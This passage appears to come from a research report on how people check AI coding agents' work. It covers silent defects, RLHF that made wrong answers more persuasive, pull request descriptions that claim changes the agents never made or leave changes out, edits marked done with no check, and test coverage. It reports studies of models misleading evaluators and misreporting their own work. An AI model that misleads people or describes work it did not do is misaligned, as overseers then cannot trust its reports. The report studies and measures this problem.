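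Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but it performed just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they judged which explanations were verifiable. One of their five successes also seems to be a trivia study that Bansal and colleagues had listed as a failure because the AI outperformed even top players.

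By this argument, an agent's explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the agent reached its answer, as long as it gives the delegator something to check. A developer who doubts the agent's stated reasons for a fix can still use the line number it supplies.

Fok and Weld also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong answer over-reliance, because nobody knows until later which answers were wrong. They would ask whether the person had reason to expect the AI to outperform the person. By that standard, a delegator who accepts work on the strong signal in the invented example has decided well, even in the 3 cases in 100 where the work is wrong.

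### Passing checks and confident users

Most of this research concerns systems that give advice on a single question. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to delegation. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function for them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement, which the researchers call a silent defect. In the other two the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

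The design determines how strongly a passing check indicated correct code. All the correct solutions passed at first, and so did half the incorrect ones, so correct solutions were twice as likely to pass (a likelihood ratio of 2). Since only a third of the solutions started out correct, a pass raised the chance that the code was correct from one in three to one in two.

Participants caught 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of two rounds, their confidence averaged 4.12 after a miss, almost as high as the 4.30 after a catch. The time they took was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into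 repairing the code. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught the defect, which fits with stopping to read and think.

A visible failure may briefly sharpen people's attention. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 result, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain part of that rise.

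The laboratory experiment used small functions, and the agent's first attempt was wrong two times in three. A developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to be suspicious. In an interview before the experiment, one person admitted to not looking at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

### When training makes wrong work more convincing

In that experiment the researchers planted errors that the checks would miss, but training might produce such errors unintentionally. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings scores the answers of the model being trained. If people rate convincing wrong answers highly, the model being trained could learn to produce them.

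*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers rewarded the first model according to predicted human approval. For the second, they replaced approval with whether the code passed the problem's two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

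Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved the wrong output more often afterwards.

| Wrong outputs that people judged correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
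| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The same kind of test now had a lower likelihood ratio because training had removed the errors that such tests expose.

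Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model that scored the answers never saw the passage. The model that wrote the answers saw only a short opening portion, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. In those cases the model can't learn to answer correctly, so training can only make it more persuasive. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the scores no longer rose at the expense of correctness. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators also work with partial information.

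Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, the one that used questions and a reward based on general preferences, and did not repeat the human evaluations. People did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers in 2024, but it is uncertain whether ordinary training would have produced those answers. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and other evidence also suggests this. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's training data, in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

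### Do lower costs, higher stakes or expertise help?

Explanations have a mixed record, but they sometimes help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted judgments about tutoring, cites work where causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable, and other work where highlights placed directly in a question made the answer easier to judge. Explanations may fail mainly when checking them takes a lot of effort, when little is at stake, or when the reader is a novice.

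Making answers easier to check has the best support, since checking took little effort in both the maze studies and the factual questions. But an easier check improves accuracy only if it covers the part that is wrong. In the last of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve people used a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's "reasonable" process, and some participants in the HANSEL study similarly accepted answers because the agent had taken the expected steps. Citations reassure in the same way when nobody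 opens them, since a randomly chosen citation looks like one that supports the sentence.

Higher stakes probably make people check more. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they would not use an AI's output directly for high-priority work, but that is a stated intention. None of these experiments varied the stakes, though several paid for accuracy. Bansal and colleagues set the bonuses for the review tasks so that nobody could earn them by copying the AI, and explanations still did not help. Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct and fully confident judgment of a program and $1 for an incorrect one, and evaluators still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. These small payments may not motivate people as much as being responsible for a live payment system.

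In the coding experiment, programmers with more expertise caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones still only 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that delegators need to know the work itself and gain little from practice at delegating it.

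Skill also matters after someone has found an error. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers anyone can check perfectly. A person who solves 80% of the problems alone would reach 82% with its help, and one who solves 50% would reach 55%. Checking tells both when to reject an answer, but they then have to solve the problem themselves or send it back.

According to *AI Knows Best?*, people are also more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict, but two explanations that are wrong in the same way can doubly mislead them. An agent that writes both its summary and its task list can easily make the two agree. A delegator who compares the summary with an independent record, such as the shop server's log of Anna's login, has a chance of seeing a conflict.

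## What can a reviewer check in an agent's pull request?

An agent writes the description in its pull request, but version control software generates the diff from the code. The agent can't alter the diff without altering the code, so a reviewer can check the description against the diff. If the description of a login fix mentions a new test and the diff contains none, the description is wrong.

### What a diff shows and leaves out

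A diff lists every line the agent added, removed or edited in the project's files, usually with a few unchanged lines around each edit. The diff for the login fix shows one edited line and one new test, so the reviewer can be sure that the agent changed nothing else in the code. However, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) warn in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* that GitHub may cut very large diffs short when it supplies them to other programs.

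The diff does not show what the code does when it runs. A reviewer can read that the new line converts the address to lower case, but can't see whether the login page reaches that line or whether the database stores addresses the way the agent assumed. Tests can show some of this if they run the right code.

The diff also leaves out the reasons for a change. The edited line would look the same whether the agent had checked how the shop stores addresses or guessed. The diff shows only the solution the agent kept. Perhaps the agent first tried making the database ignore capitals, found that this slowed every login, and went back. A reviewer who would have preferred that approach can't learn from the diff that the agent tried it, or why the agent dropped it. The agent can explain this in the description, but then the reviewer is relying on the agent's account again.

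The hardest gap to notice is code that should have changed but didn't. If the shop's password-reset page has its own copy of the email lookup, every line of the login diff could be correct while customers who type a capital letter in their email address still can't reset their passwords. To find the second copy, the reviewer has to know the rest of the project or search it.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers point to code outside the diff. He used a program to search 92,042 comments that people had left on specific lines of agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one case, an agent had changed a guide to a software library, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to another function, defined in a file the agent had not touched.

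The program missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher, and a count of comments leaves out omissions that reviewers overlooked. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, mostly between small and mid-sized projects. Farrag found a similar pattern in people's pull requests, with no robust difference from agents', so the problem seems to come from reviewing changes in a large project, whoever wrote them.

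### Scoring descriptions against diffs

Much of the research on agents' pull request descriptions uses AIDev, a dataset that *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced. It contains public pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars each. The agents opened them between December 2024 and July 2025, so the results describe models more than a year old. Codex opened 65% of them, so any average across the subset mostly describes Codex.

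Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, took 23,247 closed pull requests from this subset and scored how well each description matched its diff. The score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Scope: does the length of the description suit the amount of code changed?
- File type: if the description mentions tests or documentation, did the agent change such files?
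- Task type: does the wording fit the kind of task, such as a bug fix?

Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

File type has the largest weight because it is the easiest to verify. The researchers flagged any pull request that scored below 0.61.

Suppose an agent describes a bug fix at a suitable length (0.9) and in words that mostly fit a bug fix (0.7), but claims new tests and an updated guide that are missing from the diff (0.3 for file type). The weighted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, just low enough for the pull request to be flagged. With 0.35 for file type, it would have scored 0.62 and passed.

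In total, 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below the threshold.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted, if not flagged | Accepted, if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 87.2% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 58.3% | 45.5% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 80.0% | 28.3% |

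The last column rests on only two flagged pull requests for Claude Code and eleven for Devin.

The researchers sorted 432 pull requests by hand according to what was wrong with their descriptions, some of which were only partly misaligned. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was what they call phantom changes, where the description claims a change that the agent did not make. Another 22.0% of descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or placeholders. A reviewer can catch phantom changes by looking for each claimed change in the diff. To catch omitted changes, the reviewer has to go through the diff and check that the description mentions each one.

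### Why so few descriptions were flagged

The 1.7% is far below the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim. Errors in the score explain only a little of the difference. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the score caught only 55% of those they judged misaligned, while 74% of its flags were correct. If both rates held across the whole dataset, about 2.3% of the descriptions would be clearly misaligned. The true figure could be higher, because the missed cases are among the pull requests with high scores. Nearly all pull requests score high, but the researchers drew only half of their 600 from that group.

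Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Gong and colleagues counted only descriptions that were clearly misaligned as a whole and treated partly aligned ones as aligned. Yang and colleagues counted any description with at least one unsupported claim. The score also doesn't test whether any claim is true. If the login fix were in a function that the login page never calls, a description claiming success could still score well because it had a suitable length, mentioned a test that exists and read like a bug fix. Such overstatements made up most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified, and comparing a description with a list of changed files can't expose them.

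### Do poor descriptions get pull requests rejected?

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. These data don't establish that misleading descriptions made reviewers trust the agents less.

Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance rates between flagged and unflagged pull requests. It opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the published figures imply that maintainers accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 52 in the full dataset.

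Abandoned work could cause both the poor description and the rejection. If a run fails or the delegator loses interest after GitHub's agent opens a draft pull request, the draft may still describe changes the agent only planned, and nobody will merge it. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some flagged pull requests were unfinished. Reviewers who had caught a false description would probably have objected to it, but flagged pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others.

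The association remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. None of these factors shows whether the agent had finished the work, and the researchers say that their analysis does not establish cause. Flagged pull requests that merged took an average of 55.8 hours to do so, compared with 16.0 for the rest. The researchers describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but this is elapsed time, which can include weekends when nobody is working on it.

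Poor descriptions could not explain most rejections, because only about 6% of the rejected pull requests in this dataset had been flagged. Rejection for other reasons is common in the same data. Maintainers turned down 1,497 of the 3,225 bug fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026).

### Agents' pull requests compared with people's

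Agents describe their changes about as well as people do, at least by measures of textual similarity. Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones. They measured how similar each description was to its diff using two embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Agents' descriptions were slightly closer to their diffs on both models, averaging 0.94 and 0.83 against 0.93 and 0.78 for people's.

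In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code more closely than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. But agents' pull request descriptions matched their commit messages slightly less closely than people's did, at 0.86 against 0.88. They conclude that agents are better at describing single steps and worse at summing up the whole change.

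These scores are weak evidence of accuracy. Comparing descriptions with commit messages leaves out the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in both places scores well. Even when the comparison is with the diff, a description can score well for being about the right subject. The agent that listed seven new tooltips when it had added six would probably score almost as high as an accurate one. Gong and colleagues tried using an embedding model to detect misaligned descriptions. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in their labelled sample were correct.

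The studies differ somewhat on the size of agents' changes. Pham and Ghaleb found almost identical medians for lines changed, 90 for agents and 88 for people, but agents touched fewer files (three versus four) and made fewer commits (one versus two). Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents also changed fewer lines. They included only merged pull requests and added up the changes in each commit, which may count a line again each time a later commit rewrites it. Since people made more commits, this could make people's changes look larger than they were.

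Averages also hide how sharply Claude Code differs from the other agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a median of 495 changed lines per pull request for Claude Code, against 52 for people and 61 to 96 for the other four agents. Claude Code's pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours against one to four for the others. The size may explain the wait, since reviewers generally prefer small changes, but the study has only 459 pull requests from Claude Code and can't separate the effect of size from that of the kind of work people gave it.

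### How often developers undo agents' changes

Reverts (commits that undo earlier changes) give some idea of what reviewers let through. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, searched for them in 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Kraishan used the same dataset but followed merged pull requests for 90 days and included people's work for comparison. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers commits in a much larger collection of repositories. Their results appear to conflict because each study counted different things.

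| Source | What it counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oukay and colleagues | Pull requests containing at least one reverting commit | 2.66% overall, from 0.7% (Codex) to 7.6% (Copilot) | Not given |
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests with a revert in the following 90 days | 6.1% (Codex), 10.5% (Claude Code), 11.4% (Cursor), 12.5% (Copilot), 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Reverted commits | 1.1% (Claude Code) | 1.6% |

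A reverting commit inside a pull request may only undo the agent's own earlier step in that pull request, before anyone merged it. Kraishan's rates are higher partly because of his method. He looked at later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most and flagged those whose messages described a revert. In a busy file, such a commit may have undone somebody else's change. The method also misses cases where developers rewrite bad code without calling it a revert. His comparison between agents and people is more useful than the rates themselves, because the same flaws affect both groups. Codex did better than people, Devin did worse, and the other three agents did not differ significantly from people. People did not assign tasks to agents at random, so an agent may do well because it gets easier work.

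Oukay and colleagues also read 500 reverting commits to find out why the changes were reverted. Unintended side effects and overengineering accounted for 22%, code that did not work correctly for another 22%, poor code quality for 18%, and problems with dependencies (outside software the project uses) for 12%. A reviewer has a reasonable chance of spotting overengineering in a diff because the surplus code is visible. Incorrect behaviour is much harder to spot without running the code.

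Other measures of what happens after merging depend even more on method. Pham and Ghaleb found that 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents introduced later disappeared, compared with 4.10% of those that people introduced. The median time to disappearance was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such findings depend on researchers' choices. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared agents' code with people's in 88 defensible ways.

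For agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, the code tended to stay unmodified longer than people's code, and almost no choice of analysis reversed this. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the analysis. When the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than people's. When they accounted for lines in the same repository changing together, only three did. This correction makes sense because a developer who deletes a folder removes thousands of lines with one decision.

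### How closely people look

A merged pull request may not have been reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people and AI produced together received no review or comment from anyone except the person who opened them. That person may have read the diff carefully, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked how they review an agent's code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests or checks. Only 2% said that reviewing the code was generally not challenging, while 55% had trouble reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line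 review could not keep up with the code that agents generate.

The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. They are also self-reports, and people may overstate how often they inspect diffs. Their reported difficulty with plausible code is consistent with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where programmers caught fewer than half of the silent defects.

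The survey also found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved some kind of agent action, such as running a command or using an outside service, without looking closely. Such actions may leave nothing in the diff. However, developers who inspected diffs less often approved requests to read secrets or run destructive commands without a close look.

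### When the number of pull requests doubles

Reviewing could become harder as agents produce more code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests with the help of AI. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

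The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than pull requests did, and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
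| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so the smaller share of reviews with comments doesn't prove that people read less. But reviewers also had more to read in AI-authored pull requests, which changed a median of 66 lines after the target was set, compared with 41 for the others.

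AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The decline in review was company-wide, and not simply a matter of AI-authored pull requests slipping past reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar trend in a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, where human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests with and without traceable AI use.

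Despite all this, the company's merge and revert rates hardly changed. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. In any case, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because reviewers who approve more readily will merge bad changes along with good ones.

The revert rate is better evidence, since developers can revert a change that reviewers wrongly approved. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if lighter review had let through many changes that immediately broke things. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-authored work soon after merging it. In the following one or two weeks, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop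 in quality.

They are weaker evidence against a gradual one. The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises, as happened here when reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold and all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes, which would make labelled work look better than it is next to unlabelled work. And faults lead to reverts only when developers notice them. A security hole that nobody has exploited, or code that works today but will be hard to change next year, would not raise either rate.

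## When do test results and execution logs show that code works?

A diff can't show what code does when it runs, so a reviewer has to run the code or rely on a record of someone else running it. That record is usually test output. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers call this comparison an assertion, and the test fails if it is false. The new test for the login fix logs in as "Anna@Example.com" and asserts that the shop lets her in.

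The output "48 passed" supports the claim that customers can log in only if five things are true.

| What has to be true | How it could be false on the login task | Where the delegator can look |
|---|---|---|
| The command ran the relevant tests | The new test is in a file whose name the test program doesn't recognise, so the program never runs it | The command in the log, and the number of tests before and after |
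| The tests ran on the delivered version | The agent edited the code again after testing it | The order of edits and test commands in the trace |
| The tests ran the changed lines | The test calls an old copy of the login code | A coverage report, which lists the lines that ran |
| An assertion could have failed | The test asserts only that the login page returns some response | The result of the same test on the old code |
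| The assertion matches the request | The test expects a message telling Anna to retype her address in lower case | The original instruction, or tests that someone else wrote |

The execution log is the part of the trace that records each command and its output. It usually shows whether the tests ran, but it can mislead a reader who checks only whether the command succeeded. Programs return an exit code when they finish, and 0 means success. Agents often shorten long test output by passing it through a second program that keeps the last few lines. By default, many command shells then return the second program's exit code, so the command can return 0 even when tests failed.

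### Edits with no check afterwards

In *Soei*, a preprint from October 2026, Intel employees Khan and Kumar K S measured how often an agent stops without checking its last edit. They analysed every transcript of Copilot's agent mode on Khan's own workstation, which covered 45 sessions of real work from April to October 2026. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each lasting from one human message to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of these.

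A program then searched each of the 893 episodes for any check after the last code edit. Tests counted, but so did compiling the code, running the edited script or opening the changed page in a browser. The program found no check in 224 episodes, or 25.1%. To estimate the program's error rate, the first author inspected 30 random episodes with each label. He agreed with 25 of the 30 "unverified" labels (83.3%) and 29 of the 30 "verified" ones (96.7%). The researchers used these rates to correct the estimate:

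Corrected share = 0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes that the program correctly labelled unverified, and the second is the share it wrongly labelled verified. The result is that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the program gave 42.1%, because it overlooked build commands and test scripts with unusual names. Of the 3,697 checks the final version found, only 166 (4.5%) were formal tests. In 40.3% the agent ran what it had changed, and in 20.5% it looked at a web page. A delegator who searches a log only for test output could miss most of the checking an agent did.

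The agents also kept to-do lists. Of the 322 items they marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. This share is probably higher than the 23.4% partly because of when agents run their tests. If an agent marks three items complete and then tests them together, all three count as unchecked, but the episode counts as verified.

The researchers also found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) failed or never completed. The agents may have noticed some of these failures and tried again, so fewer than 40 changes may be missing. But a display that logs each change when the agent requests it would show all 40 as applied.

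These figures could be too low because the program recorded that a check ran but not whether it passed, so it accepted failed checks as proof. They could be too high because the program could not see testing that the developer did by hand outside the agent. The first author also supplied the sessions, judged the samples and used his mistakes to revise the rules. Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot and do not claim that the rates hold for other developers or agents. They cite AgentLens, a study in which 10.7% of an agent's successful benchmark runs showed repeated breakages, blind retries or missing verification, but that category is broader and the setting is different.

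### Do the tests run the changed lines?

A check after the last edit is of little use if it never runs the code that the agent changed. Researchers measure this with diff coverage:

Diff coverage = changed lines that a test ran ÷ all changed lines that can run

In the AIDev subset of popular repositories, the share of agents' pull requests that added or edited a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*). Most of the growth came from Codex, which added or edited tests in 31% of its pull requests in May and 58% in July, while Devin's rate stayed near a third.

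People also often leave out tests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no trace of one, all from 391 Java repositories. Overall, 60.1% of the pull requests with agents and 59.4% of the others changed test code, but developers used agents more in projects that test less. For changes of the same size within a typical repository, the shares were 55.0% with agents and 45.8% without. An earlier study by the same group, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), found only a small difference (42.9% against 40.0%), but it did not compare pull requests within the same repository.

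These tests may not run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which agents changed code that tests should cover. Only 49.6% also changed tests. The researchers ran the test suites of the merged pull requests in every project they could build, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. Where the agent had changed tests, they ran the suite with and without those changes.

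| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that the project's existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| If the agent changed tests: coverage without its test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| If the agent changed tests: coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| If the agent changed tests: pull requests where this raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Lines in new error-handling blocks that no test ran | 86.0% | 81.0% |

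In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. If the agent adds no tests in such a case, the test results would be the same whether the new lines were right or wrong. Passing tests can still show that the tested parts of the project work as before.

Agents' tests often failed to raise coverage, for different reasons in Java and Python. In Java, existing tests often covered every changed line already. In Python they rarely did, and 74.8% of the pull requests without a coverage gain contained new tests that ran other code. A reviewer who sees a new test file in the diff could easily mistake it for evidence about the change.

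The Java results come from only ten repositories, mostly smaller than the rest, and the agents date from 2025. There is also little sign that agents cover their changes with tests less well than people do. Milanese and colleagues measured coverage in 95 Java repositories that they could build, and detected no difference between agent-supported and human pull requests in how well tests covered changed production code. In pull requests that changed only tests, the tests from agent-supported work covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups.

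### Could the test have failed?

Coverage shows that a line ran, but not that a test checked its result. A test that logs in and asserts nothing still covers the login code. In the Java comparison, tests added with an agent's help were more likely than tests written by people to include a check on whether the result was right, so missing assertions are not a particular weakness of agents. But an assertion can be too weak to detect the fault it should catch.

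One remedy is to run the new test on both the old and the new code. On the login task, the reviewer (or an automated job) would add only the new test to the version from before the fix and run it. It should fail because the shop can't find "Anna@Example.com". The reviewer would then apply the fix and run the test again, and it should pass. The test that used a mock database would pass both times, which would show that it doesn't detect the bug. An agent can include both outputs in its report, each with the commit identifier of the version tested.

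It also matters why the test fails on the old code. If the fix introduces a new function and the test calls it by name, the test will fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist there, even if the function is useless. The method also doesn't suit changes that should leave behaviour alone, such as reorganising code. For those, reviewers want tests that pass both before and after the change, which developers call regression tests.

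Mutation testing applies the same check to many possible faults. A program makes copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on each copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. The table shows three mutants of the login code and the results that three sets of tests would give for each.

| Deliberate fault | Test with a mock database | Test with a real copy of the database | The same, plus a login with a wrong password |
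|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the conversion to lower case | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Convert the address to capitals instead | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Skip the password comparison | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Mutation score | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All three sets pass on the correct code and could cover the changed line, but only the last would fail if an agent "fixed" the login by letting everybody in.

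Mutation testing is slow because every mutant needs its own run. A suite that takes three seconds needs ten minutes for 200 mutants, so it makes sense to mutate only the changed lines. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original, such as one that converts the address to lower case twice. No test can catch these, so a low score may not mean the tests are weak. The method can also only alter code that exists, so it would not reveal that the agent forgot the second copy of the email lookup on the password-reset page.

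Old tests need attention as well as new ones. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests add tests more often than people's do but modify and delete existing ones less often. This eases the worry that agents delete inconvenient tests, but it may also leave outdated tests in place. They cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. An agent that responds to failures gets no signal from such a test.

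### Tests that someone else wrote

If an agent misunderstands the instruction, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A delegator can avoid relying on them by using tests from someone else, such as a colleague or whoever filed the original bug report. Short of a formal proof, this is the most direct check that the code does what the delegator wanted, but its reliability depends on the quality of the outside tests.

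Benchmarks for coding agents show how hard it is to write tests that establish whether code works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent sees a problem's description and the old code but never the tests, which come from the pull request that originally fixed the problem. Some tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new, and others are regression tests. Although three experts had reviewed each problem, the research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

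OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests a higher share. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems had no flaws.

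In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. The missing name alone would also have made the tests fail on the old code, whatever the diagram tool did. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that weren't in the description. The original fix behind one mathematics task solved three problems, but the description mentioned only one.

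OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so its sample was suited to finding tests that reject correct code. Tests that accept wrong code would mostly be among the problems that models pass. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory, which is another reason to distrust passes. A model that remembers the fix may know a function name it could not have worked out.

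OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, and AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200. In the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had independently audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

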